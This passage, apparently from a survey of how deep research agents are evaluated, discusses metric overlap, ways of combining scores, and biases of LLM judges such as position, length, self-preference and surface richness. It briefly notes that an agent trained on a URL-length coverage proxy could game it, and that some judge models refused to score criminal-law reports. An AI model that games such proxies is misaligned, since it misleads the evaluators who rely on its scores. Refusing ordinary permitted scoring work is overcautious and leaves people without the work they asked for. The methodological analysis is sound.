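Quality, reliability and coverage are also less distinct for agents than for reports. Applying the three formulas to all twelve agents in Cheng and colleagues' results gives nearly the same ranking for quality and reliability. Only o4-mini Deep Research and Tongyi DeepResearch, in sixth and seventh place, swap positions, and the Spearman correlation is 0.99. Someone choosing among these agents would learn almost nothing more from both scores than from one. Coverage is more distinct, and its correlations with the other two are 0.67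 and 0.69. Perplexity's agent ranked fifth for both quality and reliability but last for coverage.

Such overlap may come from halo, where a good general impression of a report affects every mark it gets, or from the fact that careful researchers, human or AI, tend to be better at most things. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, warns that raw correlations between marks for different traits mostly reflect real ability and do not prove halo on their own.

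Asking people only which report is better overall cannot settle whether quality, reliability and coverage are separate. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) scores reports for relevance, faithfulness to sources and quality. Seven of the co-authors compared 210 pairs of reports, without knowing which system had written each one, and chose the better report overall. The study then compared five of its six metrics with these choices. Kappa was 0.89 for clarity and 0.86 for citation precision. If each side won about half the time, those kappas mean 94% and 93% agreement. Leaving ties aside, clarity and citation precision must then have favored the same report in at least 87% of pairs. Such frequent agreement is little evidence that the two metrics measure different things. They may have agreed so often because the systems were very unequal, with key point recall ranging from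 6% to 73%.

Among the stronger systems, however, the same metrics gave different rankings. Perplexity's agent covered 73% of the key points with a citation precision of 56%, while GPT Researcher, an open-source agent, covered 61% with a citation precision of 89%. Their clarity scores were about three points apart (89.5 and 86.4), so a reader judging by the prose would not have noticed either gap.

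Better evidence comes from revising a report and seeing which scores change. In *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to revise their own reports and scored both versions for comprehensiveness, factuality and presentation. One instruction asked the agents only to reflect on the report and revise it. These are the results for Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research on one of the three question sets.

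| Sonar Deep Research | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Comprehensiveness | 70.9 | 65.7 |
| Cited claims that their sources support | 71.7 | 16.1 |

Sonar's reports looked better after revision, but their citations had become nearly useless. The same thing happened on the other two sets. An agent from the software company LangChain showed a different pattern. Its revisions gained three to four points for comprehensiveness on every set and lost three to nine for the support of cited claims, while presentation hardly changed. The mix of strong and weak agents cannot explain these results, because each comparison uses the same agent and the same questions. Sonar's citations might have failed because of scrambled links rather than invented claims, but in either case readers can't use them to check the claims.

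Another reason for caution about QRC-Eval is that Mind2Report came first on all seven metrics of a test its own developers designed. Before storing a piece of evidence, the agent checks whether the facts are supported and recent enough, and whether there are enough examples or perspectives. Those checks closely resemble the metrics for hallucination, temporality and source breadth. That overlap is fair, since an agent ought to aim for what its developers think makes a good report. But people with other priorities might have chosen metrics on which it did less well, and the experts' ratings of 50 reports cannot rule that out. The questions and saved pages are public, so another team could repeat the test with its own agents and raters.

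Such overlaps of interest are common. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* has co-authors at Alibaba, whose Qwen agent ranked first for overall quality. The researchers had also used 120 Qwen reports to adjust their judge's instructions.

### Which metric belongs where

QRC-Eval counts missing key points against quality, whereas most other tests would count them against coverage. *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), for instance, treats factuality (whether claims have support) and coverage (whether relevant information is missing) as complementary. This choice can change how an agent is judged. Perplexity's agent was last of twelve for coverage in QRC-Eval's sense, but fifth for the share of key points it included. For o3 Deep Research, moving relevance to coverage would raise quality from 71.4 to 79.2, and content coverage would be 63.5.

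Relevance correlates more strongly with the experts' ratings of quality than with their ratings of coverage, which appears to support the original arrangement. But if the experts understood "coverage" as the range of sources, as QRC-Eval does, they would naturally have treated missing content as a quality problem. The correlations show that the metrics fit the labels, but not that the labels are well chosen.

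Search depth is the strangest of the seven because it scores a page by the number of parts in its address. A blog post whose address has four parts (year, month, day and title) scores 100, while a city's full evaluation of its bike-share scheme, one step below the home page, scores 25. A PDF four steps down scores 105, since the formula has no upper limit. Yet search depth has a correlation of 0.72 with the experts' coverage ratings, perhaps because agents that search thoroughly end up on specific pages, which tend to have longer addresses than home pages.

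A proxy like this works only while no one optimizes for it. Cheng and colleagues concede that an agent could raise its breadth and depth scores by picking many different websites or long URLs, but they saw no deliberate attempt to do so. This is weak reassurance, because the agents they tested had no incentive to favor long URLs. Training an agent to maximize the coverage score would create that incentive.

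Other tests use different categories. *DeepScholar-Bench* (Patel, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses knowledge synthesis, retrieval quality and verifiability to score "related work" sections, the part of a scientific paper that reviews earlier research. The table shows which heading each of five tests uses for each kind of metric.

| Test | Content included | Support for claims | Writing and organisation | Choice of sources |
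|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality | Reliability | Quality (headings only) | Coverage |
| Ning and colleagues | Relevance | Faithfulness | Quality | No score |
| *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* | Quality | Factuality | Quality and redundancy | No score |
| Chen and colleagues | Comprehensiveness | Factuality | Presentation | No score |
| Patel and colleagues | Knowledge synthesis | Verifiability | Knowledge synthesis | Retrieval quality |

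All five tests separate support for claims from content and writing, though they use four different names for it. But three of the five group content with writing or organisation, so good organisation can make up for missing content. RACE, the scoring method of DeepResearch Bench, also groups them. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (2025) lists RACE's four dimensions of report quality as comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability.

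Some metrics don't fit neatly into any category. Ning and colleagues count how often a report contradicts a key point and classify the result as relevance, although it has more to do with truth. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* treats redundancy as a separate category because a judge that reads the whole report often misses repetition. It therefore gives the judge two paragraphs at a time, up to 30 pairs per report, and averages the scores, which range from 0 (repetitive) to 4 (no repetition).

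Chen and colleagues' division is the easiest of these to understand, because each heading covers one thing and has a name that means roughly what a newcomer would expect. It leaves out the choice of sources, which matters in medicine or law, where a claim may rest on an untrustworthy source. More headings can help show where a report is weak, and *DEER* (2025) even has a separate mark for whether a report makes its scope clear. But finer marks can also be harder to get right. In *CompareDR*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found that their automatic evaluator matched people's overall preference on 86% of 80 pairs of reports, but matched their preference on each of five dimensions on only 59% to 79%.

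### Combining the scores

A leaderboard needs one number per agent, so most evaluators combine their scores. The simplest way is to take the arithmetic mean. Of the three invented bike-share reports, Report B has the highest mean of quality, claims supported and key points present, even though it is the least reliable.

The geometric mean is a common alternative. It multiplies the scores and takes a root:

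$$\text{Arithmetic mean} = \frac{Q + R + C}{3}, \qquad \text{Geometric mean} = (Q \times R \times C)^{1/3}$$

Scores of 90, 90 and 30 have an arithmetic mean of 70, the same as three scores of 70, but their geometric mean is 62. Huang and colleagues use the geometric mean to combine the breadth and depth of a report's content so that a weakness in either lowers the total. Evaluators can also use the lowest score or set a minimum that a report must reach.

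| Rule | Report A (90, 95, 40) | Report B (85, 70, 90) | Report C (50, 90, 80) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 75.0 | 81.7 | 73.3 | B |
| Geometric mean | 69.9 | 81.2 | 71.1 | B |
| Lowest of the three | 40 | 70 | 50 | B |
| At least 80 for both reliability and coverage | Fails | Fails | Passes | C |

The geometric mean moves C ahead of A, because A's 40 for coverage now lowers its overall score more. B still comes first, as it also does when the reports are ranked by their lowest score. But a 70 does not mean the same thing under each heading. A quality score of 70 out of 100 means the writing is decent, but a reliability score of 70% means that 15 of B's 50 claims lack support, which would be alarming in a report to a minister. No average can account for this difference unless someone first decides how bad a 70 is under each heading.

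The geometric mean also responds to ratios, so a rise from 1 to 2 counts as much as a rise from 40 to 80. This matters a great deal when some scores are close to zero. Patel and colleagues use the geometric mean to combine seven metrics, on which OpenAI's agent came first. The scores below, which run from 0 to 1, compare OpenAI's agent with DeepScholar-ref, one version of the researchers' own system.

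| Metric | OpenAI DeepResearch | DeepScholar-ref (GPT-4.1, o3) |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Key points covered | 0.392 | 0.384 |
| Relevance of sources | 0.629 | 0.645 |
| Important references found | 0.187 | 0.167 |
| Importance of documents | 0.124 | 0.007 |
| Citation precision | 0.399 | 0.824 |
| Sentences with full support | 0.138 | 0.760 |
| **Geometric mean** | **0.309** | **0.285** |
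| Arithmetic mean | 0.389 | 0.521 |

The two are almost level on the first four metrics. DeepScholar-ref supports its sentences more than five times as often, and its citations are twice as precise. It still loses because of the document importance metric, which compares the citation counts of a system's sources with those of a human author's sources. Both systems do badly on this metric, but DeepScholar-ref scores 0.007 and the other system scores 0.124, almost 18 times as much, and that ratio has a large effect on the geometric mean. Without this metric, DeepScholar-ref would lead by 0.53 to 0.36. Patel and colleagues deserve some credit for keeping a rule that puts their own system behind. A score of exactly zero on any metric would make the whole geometric mean zero, just as having no four-word matches does in BLEU.

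Multiplying scores doesn't guarantee that every weakness will noticeably lower the final score, either. *Dr. Bench* (2025) multiplies a quality score by one factor for staying on topic and another for citing trusted sources. Kimi-K2 had the highest quality score, 0.67, but fell to fourth place, mainly because of its topic factor. The source factor has little effect. It is 1 for a report that cites no trusted sources and can reach 1.2 at most, but among the 13 systems tested it ranged only from 1.003 to 1.038, so differences in sources changed the systems' relative scores by less than 4%.

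Weights make priorities explicit, but close results can depend on them. Wu and colleagues give 30% each to responsiveness (doing what the question asks) and evidence, and 20% each to insight and readability. In their November 2026 results, ChatGPT Deep Research led with 83.08, and LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, had 82.62. ChatGPT scored higher on evidence and readability, and LongCat on responsiveness and insight. Moving four percentage points of weight from readability to insight would put LongCat first, and nobody could say that 20% is a more correct weight for readability than 16%. Several of the researchers work at Meituan, so they evidently did not choose the weights to make their own agent win.

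Cheng and colleagues avoid choosing weights by ranking the agents on each of the seven metrics and averaging the ranks. But reliability still counts for three-sevenths of the result, because it has three metrics and the other two headings have two each. Ranks also ignore the size of a gap. On source breadth, Mind2Report's ten-point lead over o3 Deep Research and Grok's half-point lead over Gemini each count as one place. Even so, average rank had a correlation of −0.916 with the experts' overall satisfaction (a lower rank number is better), stronger than for any single metric. A combined score can be a fair guide to how much people will like a report without showing whether they can rely on it.

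The judge can also give an overall mark, but it is then hard to know how the parts contributed. In *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports*, Gemini's agent had the second-highest average of four systems across comprehensiveness, coherence, clarity and insight, but the same judge gave it the lowest mark for overall quality. Its reports were the longest, and the researchers suspect that the judge was biased against long reports.

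For research reports, setting a minimum score for each important heading and averaging scores only for the reports that pass works better than any of these. Good prose can't make up for unsupported claims, and a minister and a policy analyst can set different minimums for the same scores. The weakness is that a modest change in a score or a minimum can change the outcome. If a checker wrongly rejected five more of Report C's 40 claims, C's reliability score would drop from 90% to 77.5% and no report would pass. If the minimum for reliability were 70% instead of 80%, Report B would pass alongside C and win on the average. Evaluators should set the minimums before they see any scores, and publish the separate scores so that readers can apply their own minimums.

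## Language models as judges of a whole report

Many of the scores described so far came from an LLM judge. Some judges do a narrow task, such as deciding whether a web page supports one claim. Judging a whole report is harder to do well and harder to check, because the judge has to read thousands of words, decide what matters for the question and weigh the report's strengths against its weaknesses.

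### What the judge receives and returns

Pointwise scoring is the simplest arrangement: the judge receives a question and one report and returns a number. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical prompt. It assigns the model the role of a strict and objective expert, supplies the research question and the report, and asks for an overall score from 0 to 10. The model returns only the score, in a fixed format that a program can read. Other prompts also ask for reasons.

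In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and two reports, A and B, and returns A, B or a tie. Some prompts allow degrees, such as "slightly better". In listwise ranking, the judge receives several reports at once and returns them in order or scores each one. In all three cases, the evaluator can add a rubric, a reference report or both.

These protocols differ greatly in the number and length of the requests they need. Scoring nine reports on one question separately takes nine judgments, while comparing every pair takes 36, or 72 if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ranking them takes only one request, but that request can be very long. In one of the ranking tasks that Chen, Dong and colleagues use, the judge reads four scientific surveys that total about 115,000 tokens on average.

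A judge can also compare every report with the same baseline, which takes fewer comparisons, so nine reports need only nine. *FS-Researcher* (2026) describes this method for DeepConsult, a set of business questions. The judge compares each report with the baseline, commonly a report by OpenAI's agent, on four dimensions and records a win, a loss or a tie. But if two reports both beat the baseline, the result doesn't show which is better.

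Wins and losses can also become ratings. In the Elo system, which comes from chess, each agent has a rating *R* that rises when it wins and falls when it loses, and the gap between two ratings predicts the result of their next meeting:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

*DR-Arena* rates six AI search systems this way. In January 2026, the top system had 1084 points, the second 1054 and the last 921. On the usual Elo scale, the top system should beat the second 54% of the time and the last 72% of the time. The ranking had a Spearman correlation of 0.94 with one based on people's votes. For six systems without ties, this means the two rankings differ only in the order of two neighbouring systems.

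A single rating makes sense only if the judge's preferences are consistent. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) warns that LLM judges can rank A above B, B above C and C above A, and that Elo ratings depend on the order in which a program processes the results. Such cycles may be rare with a careful procedure. Wu and colleagues found cycles in 34 of 11,305 groups of three in *CompareDR*, where the judge compared reports on one guideline at a time and saw each pair in both orders.

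Different protocols can also suit different criteria. *LiveResearchBench* (2025), a set of 100 tasks that need live web searches, combines four protocols. Wu and colleagues describe it as choosing a checklist, separate scoring or comparison depending on the criterion.

### RACE: scoring against a reference report

*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores a report's quality with RACE and checks its citations with FACT. RACE is designed to adapt the marking to each question. The judge first sets weights for four dimensions: comprehensiveness, insight, instruction-following and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the results. The judge then writes specific criteria for each dimension, with weights that add up to 1. For the question about bike-share schemes, one criterion under insight might be whether the report separates rides that replaced a car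 trip from rides that replaced a walk.

The judge then reads the report together with a reference report on the same question and scores both on every criterion. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave almost everything a high score. A program averages the criterion scores within each dimension and then across the dimensions. If $S$ is the resulting total, the final score is

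$$\text{RACE} = 100 \times \frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}} + S_{\text{reference}}}$$

Here is an invented example.

| Dimension | Weight | Report | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.30 | 7 | 9 |
| Insight | 0.35 | 6 | 8 |
| Instruction-following | 0.20 | 8 | 8 |
| Readability | 0.15 | 8 | 6 |
| **Weighted total** | | **7.0** | **8.0** |

The final score is 100 × 7 / 15 = 46.7. A report as good as the reference gets 50, and one with half the reference's total gets 33.3, so scores bunch together. A RACE score of 45 means the report's total is 45/55, or 82%, of the reference's, so Du and colleagues understate the gap when they liken scores of 45 and 50 to human scores of 90 and 100.

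To check the method, experts scored 200 reports that four agents had written in answer to 50 Chinese questions. Three experts scored the four reports on each question, each taking about an hour and a half per question. The four reports on each question form six pairs, which makes 300 pairs in all. The table shows how often several versions of RACE, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, ranked the two reports in a pair in the same order as the experts' average scores.

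| Method | Pairs that match the experts |
|---|---|
| Full RACE | 71.3% |
| Without any weights | 71.1% |
| Report and reference in swapped positions | 69.6% |
| Fixed criteria instead of new ones for each question | 68.3% |
| Without the reference | 66.6% |
| Plain request for a score | 58.9% |
| Agreement among the experts | 68.4% |

The reference and the custom criteria help. The weights hardly matter, since removing them changes the result by less than one pair in 300.

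RACE appears to agree with the experts better than they agree with one another, but the comparison probably favors RACE, because its verdicts are compared with the average of three experts, which is steadier than a single expert's judgment. RACE still disagrees with that average on more than a quarter of pairs.

Agreement with the experts looks much better when measured by correlation across the four agents' average scores. RACE had a Pearson correlation of 0.995, but the plain request for a score, which matched only 59% of pairs, had 0.989. Almost any sensible method will get a high figure with four agents of clearly different quality. Within single questions, the average Spearman correlation was 0.59 for RACE and 0.44 for the plain request, even after Du and colleagues had dropped 13 questions on which the experts' own scores were inconsistent.

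RACE may also favour Gemini's agent, which came first with 48.9, because the judge was a Gemini model and the reference reports came from that same agent. *Caesar* (2026), which introduces another research agent, found that a Gemini judge gave agents from its own family 1.35 points more than other judges did, on a scale where three leading agents averaged between 16 and 26. A Claude judge gave its own family 0.98 points more. RACE's ranking does not seem to depend heavily on such favouritism, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini matched the experts on 70.8% and 70.9% of pairs when they replaced Gemini as the judge.

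Newer judges have brought only small gains. Because Google was about to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, the *DeepResearch Bench* project tested three possible replacements on the same 200 reports and published the results on its project page in May 2026. GPT-5.5 agreed with the experts on 73.0% of pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 on 71.0%. The project chose GPT-5.5, which agreed with the experts on five more pairs in 300 than the old judge did. The correlation between the judges' and the experts' average scores for the four agents fell to between 0.87 and 0.90. Disagreement among the experts probably limits how high any judge's pairwise agreement can rise.

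### Accuracy across long texts

In June 2026, Chen, Dong and colleagues published LongJudgeBench, a broader test of judges on long texts. Its texts average about 9,250 tokens, while the answers in most earlier tests averaged between 94 and 446. Its 1,944 instances include research reports, scientific surveys, medical reviews, creative writing and long chains of reasoning, all with human judgements for comparison.

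The researchers tested eight judges: Qwen3-32B with and without its thinking mode, Qwen3-Max, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.1 and Kimi-K2.6. They tested each judge in four setups: with a plain prompt, a rubric, a reference, and both a rubric and a reference. Mean accuracy across the 32 combinations was 0.564, compared with 0.5 for choosing between two texts at random. The best combination, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 0.674.

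The averages conceal large differences between tasks. These are the mean accuracies of the eight judges.

| What the judges assessed | Plain prompt | With rubric | With reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports from DeepResearch Bench | 0.548 | 0.708 | 0.627 |
| Research reports with tables, figures and layout | 0.418 | 0.479 | 0.421 |
| Structure of scientific surveys | 0.545 | 0.618 | 0.609 |
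| Content of scientific surveys | 0.581 | 0.494 | 0.543 |
| Insight in medical reviews | 0.516 | 0.476 | 0.503 |
| Creative writing | 0.577 | 0.578 | None available |
| Correctness of a final answer | 0.549 | 0.547 | 0.817 |

A reference helps most with judging whether a final answer is correct, where it serves as an answer key. Rubrics raise a judge's accuracy by 16 percentage points on reports from DeepResearch Bench, but lower it on the content of surveys and on insight in medical reviews. A rubric may distract a judge from what the experts valued if its criteria are slightly different.

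Accuracy penalizes ties heavily. When a judge scores reports separately, a program compares the scores to find which report in each pair the judge prefers, and a verdict counts as right only if it matches the experts' exactly. The experts' scores are averages, which seldom tie, so a tie from the judge is nearly always wrong. Suppose a judge gives four reports 8, 8, 8 and 7. Three of the six pairs are ties, so if the experts' scores have no ties, the judge's accuracy can't exceed 0.5, even if the fourth report really is the worst. A judge can therefore score below 0.5 and still be better than random guessing.

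Part of the gain from rubrics probably comes from fewer ties, because averaging many criteria produces finer scores. On the DeepResearch Bench reports, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 0.383 to 0.690 with a rubric, but its Kendall correlation (tau-b) rose only from 0.23 to 0.28. Across all eight judges, the correlation rose from about 0.28 to 0.33. The accuracy gain therefore greatly overstates how much rubrics improved the ordering of these reports.

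Other failures also count as wrong answers. Some prompts exceeded the model's maximum input, especially when they contained both a rubric and a reference, and some models refused to score reports about criminal law. An evaluator could avoid many of these practical problems by choosing another judge.

A more capable model was not always a better judge. GPT-5.2 had the second-lowest average accuracy of the eight with a plain prompt, and its ranking of surveys by content correlated slightly negatively with the experts' ranking. Qwen3-32B was less accurate on average with thinking (0.525) than without it (0.576). The test included no Claude or Gemini models and nothing as recent as GPT-5.5, so its averages may understate how accurate current judges are.

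### Order, length and surface richness

A judge that compares two reports should choose the same one regardless of their order. Chen, Dong and colleagues measured how often a judge chose the same position in both orders, and therefore a different report each time.

| Judge | Creative writing | Insight in medical reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 10.6% | 23.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 17.9% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-Max | 43.0% | 38.9% |
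| GPT-5.2 | 46.0% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.0% | 45.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.7% | 48.9% |

On medical reviews, GPT-5.2 was no more consistent than random guessing, which would produce contradictory verdicts on 50% of pairs. A consistent judge can still be inaccurate. Kimi-K2.6 rarely contradicted itself on creative writing, but its accuracy there was only 0.56.

Judge models differ in which position they favor. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on short summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever text came second in 794 pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was much more even, choosing the second text both times in 68 pairs and the first in 38. Gemini 2.5 Pro favored the first position in a small pilot by Wu and colleagues, who asked it which of two research reports was more readable. Its verdict reversed 20 times when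 the reports were swapped, and each time it had chosen the report shown first.

The effect of length is less clear. Chen, Dong and colleagues divided the texts in each dataset into four groups by length and tested four of the stronger judges on each group. Accuracy generally fell with length for surveys, chains of reasoning and the research reports that kept their layout. It did not fall for creative writing, and for the DeepResearch Bench reports it was highest in the second-shortest group.

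Whether judges reward length is a separate question from whether length makes them less accurate. In *Caesar*, the correlation between length and score was 0.47 across all systems. But deep research agents write longer and better texts than simpler systems, and among those agents alone the correlation was −0.13. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) tested 15 judges and found a strong preference for wordiness among cheap models and none among the most capable ones. Correcting for length could therefore improve one judge and make another worse.

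The same work explains why comparisons alone can't show whether a judge is biased towards longer reports. If a judge keeps choosing them, they may be better or the judge may favour length, and both explanations predict the same choices. Telling the two apart requires outside information, such as human judgements, or an assumption about how quality and length are related.

A related problem is surface richness, where a report contains a lot of information but little of what the reader asked for. One question in LongJudgeBench was about simulating an external electric field around a catalyst in Gaussian, a chemistry program, when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report, about 12,000 tokens long, discussed the program's commands, another program and a lot of general background, but had only a few sentences on how to handle the uncertain orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, and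 the human score was 5.87.

The same judge gave 8.85 to a report that people scored at 5.37. The report was meant to cover Anthropic's Streamable HTTP, a way of sending data between AI tools, but it was mostly about a different Anthropic product that also streams data, and the judge confused the two. The scores alone do not prove that the judge was misled, since a generally lenient judge would produce gaps like these even for good reports, but the contents of the two reports make it likely.

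### Comparing reports and scoring them separately

In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (November 2026) tried to stop judges from using length as a shortcut. The benchmark has 331 sets of two, three or four reports on the same question. Within a set, the reports differ in length by no more than 10%, excluding web addresses, and their quality scores are fairly close. A judge has to pick the best report in each set and, in sets of three or four, also rank them all.

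The researchers compared general language models with reward models. Developers train a reward model to predict which answer people will prefer, so they can use its scores to train other models. If reward models misjudge research reports, agents trained on their scores will learn the wrong behavior. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the 19 models.

| Model | Best of two | Best of three | Full order of three |
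|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 91.9 | 60.1 | 47.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 87.5 | 79.7 | 61.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.9 | 91.3 | 70.3 |
| Skywork 8B (reward model) | 68.1 | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (reward model) | 66.3 | 69.6 | 53.6 |
| Random choice | 50.0 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

Prometheus, a small language model trained specifically to judge, did no better than chance at choosing between two reports. General models did much better, although GPT-4.1 lost its advantage when there were three reports. Size and general training may matter more than whether a model writes out its verdict.

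Liu and colleagues also asked the general models to score each report separately, then compared the scores. Separate scoring did worse than direct comparison by an average of 24.8 percentage points for pairs, 26.0 for sets of three and 28.4 for sets of four. Many scores were exactly 80 or 85, so reports of different quality often tied, and a tie counted as a failure.

The advantage of comparing reports side by side may come from how models place their scores rather than from a better understanding of the reports. In the comparison of review methods for academic papers, side-by-side judging also had an advantage, but it disappeared once the researchers adjusted for where each method tended to place its scores. Separate scoring ordered the papers about as well. For research reports, asking for finer scores or averaging many criteria might therefore give separate scoring some of the same advantage.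 RACE combines the two approaches by having the judge score two reports in the same prompt.

Side-by-side judging has its own weakness, which is sensitivity to the order of the reports. Shuffling them changed the models' accuracy by up to seven percentage points. Removing web addresses made almost no difference.

To find out why judges fail, the researchers examined 52 wrong verdicts by three general models. In 63.5% of them the judge had relied on qualities that the rubric did not reward. Three other kinds of error each made up 7.7%:

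- **Gaps in knowledge.** Two judges read the earnings of a Chinese film, 154.46 *yi* yuan, as 154.46 billion and called the figure fabricated. A *yi* is 100 million, and the figure was correct. The other report gave the same number without drawing any objection.
- **Blindness to missing sources.** Gemini preferred a report with no references because of specific details such as a "60.82% power reduction", while admitting that the citations might not be real.
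- **Attention to structure.** DeepSeek-V3 chose a report for its diagrams, code and headings over one that cited the official specification.

The question in the last case was again about Streamable HTTP. DeepSeek-V3 chose a report about four times as long as the other, which is hard to reconcile with a 10% limit on differences in length.

The largest category also needs careful interpretation. The judges did not have the rubric, and "wrong" here means that a verdict disagreed with it, which is not quite the same as a mistake. One question asked whether to improve small language models by reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, or by distillation, where it learns from a larger model's output. The rubric gave a third of its weight to the reasons why distillation works better, and the report that covered them won. All three judges preferred the other report, which had newer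 evidence and 32 different references, while the winner's references led to only two sources. A knowledgeable reader might well have agreed with the judges.

### Labels that come from another judge

The correct answers in DeepResearch RewardBench came largely from language models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using RACE, scored the reports on questions from DeepResearch Bench, and o3-mini scored the others against rubrics. The report with the higher score became the correct answer. This makes the benchmark circular, because a judge can score well by sharing the biases of the model that supplied the answers. If that model overrates reports with impressive tables, for example, a judge that ignores the tables will lose points.

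Liu and colleagues reply that the two scoring models were not among those they tested and that people checked the answers. Three annotators, all with a PhD or studying for one, ranked each set using the rubrics. They agreed 63% of the time at first and about 85% after discussion. The researchers dropped sets where the annotators could not agree and sets where people and the AI scores differed completely.

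The human check makes the answers more believable, but it also makes the test easier because it removes sets where the human ranking is completely opposite. An evaluator most needs to know how a judge will behave on reports that models rate highly and people dislike, such as the one on the catalyst. High accuracy on the remaining sets is little evidence of how the judge would handle such reports.

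The scoring models were also not fully separate from the tested models, and three of the strongest scores belong to models with some connection to the answers. GPT-4.1, which did best on pairs, had helped to score some of the reports at an early stage, as the researchers acknowledge. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the best overall average, is in the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kimi-K2-Instruct, which came second on pairs, is closely related to K2-Thinking, which the researchers used to filter some of the sets. These connections don't show that the results are wrong.

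Liu and colleagues also point out that the reward models, which have no such connection, ranked in a similar order on sets of two, three and four. This suggests that the answers are not random. It does not show that general models lead reward models because they judge better, since shared preferences with Gemini 2.5 Pro or o3-mini could contribute to the lead on every kind of set.

### CompareDR: combining scores and comparisons

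*CompareDR*, also from November 2026, uses each protocol for the criteria it suits best. For requirements that a report either meets or misses, such as stating the assumptions behind a spending forecast, the judge scores each report separately from 1 to 5. For qualities such as reasoning and readability, it compares two reports on a five-step scale from clearly worse to clearly better. The study covers 40 questions and nine agents. Three people reviewed the 1,099 criteria, and Wu and colleagues then finalized them all before marking began.

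To compare content, a model first identifies each report's claims and the passages that support them. The judge then compares the relevant passages twice, once in each order. If the verdict depends on a doubtful claim, the judge can request a check of the cited source. A statistical model similar to Elo turns the comparisons into scores from 0 to 100, and the method combines these with the separate scores.

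The method agreed with a human reviewer on 69 of 80 pairs, or 86%. The reviewer called seven pairs ties, and the method missed all of them, which accounts for seven of the 11 disagreements. It agreed with the reviewer on 69 of the 73 pairs that had a clear human preference, or 95%.

But asking GPT-5.5 which of the two reports was better matched the reviewer on 67 of the 80 pairs, compared with 69 for the full method. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in agreement runs from −3.75 to 8.75 percentage points, so the full method's extra steps may have made no difference. Its total was also 69 without source checks. The recorded evaluation of all nine agents used 688 million tokens, or about 1.9 million per report. A single reviewer judged every pair, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed.

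Deliberately edited reports gave clearer results. An AI system rewrote each of 40 reports in three ways, to make it better, worse, or different but equally good, and people confirmed that the rewrites had the intended effect. The evaluation method then had to identify whether each change made the report better, worse or neither. One variant of the method used the same criteria but scored every report separately.

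| Method | Better (of 40) | Worse (of 40) | Equally good (of 39) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *CompareDR* | 32 | 19 | 26 | 65% |
| Separate scoring | 6 | 14 | 29 | 41% |
| RACE | 12 | 20 | 17 | 41% |

Comparing a revised report with the original seems to help, even though the researchers chose the best tie cut-off for each method, which should have removed much of the disadvantage of scoring reports separately. Small improvements may be easier to notice with the original alongside. The figures are somewhat optimistic because Wu and colleagues set the cut-offs on the same 119 reports they tested on. RACE also used a different judge model from the other two methods. Even the best method missed more than half of the reports that had become worse, so relying on a judge to catch bad revisions is risky.

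### What the remedies fix

The usual remedy for order effects is to run each comparison twice, once in each order. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends calling the result a tie, or asking a person, if the two verdicts differ. This stops either report from gaining by its position, but it doesn't improve the judge's ability to identify the better report. A judge that always chose the first report would produce only ties. Newer judges may need the remedy less. On 20 questions in *CompareDR*, swapping the reports reversed 6.3% of GPT-5.5's verdicts, 13.0% of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's and 15.3% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Those verdicts concerned single guidelines, so the rates for whole reports could differ.

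Comparing each report with a fixed reference, as RACE does, partly avoids the problem. Every report appears in the same position, so a constant preference for that position affects them all alike.

Matching the lengths of reports in a test of judges prevents the judges from succeeding simply by choosing the longer one, but they can still reward headings or precise-looking numbers. Lengths are also hard to match in ordinary evaluation, where the evaluator doesn't control how long the reports are. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* suggests cutting the longer text to the length of the shorter one plus 20%. That might work for chatbot answers, but it would cut off the conclusion of a research report.

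Giving the judge a reference raised RACE's agreement with experts by almost five percentage points and average accuracy in LongJudgeBench from 0.533 to 0.587. References work best when they contain something close to a right answer. For an open question, a reference gives the judge a fixed standard, but its omissions and emphasis also affect the judgement. If a report takes a useful approach that is missing from the reference, the judge has to recognise the value of that approach without the reference's help.

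Scoring the same reports with several judges shows how much the scores depend on the choice of judge. In *MiroEval* (2026), switching from a GPT judge to a Gemini judge raised the scores of six systems by 13 to 17 points but did not change their ranking. Rewording the prompt changed the scores by less than two points. In *RubricAtlas* (2026), two judges marked 989 reports against rubrics. One judge's scores were eight points lower on average, but the Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.87. Scores from different judges therefore should not appear on the same leaderboard, and the DeepResearch Bench project kept separate leaderboards while it moved to GPT-5.5.

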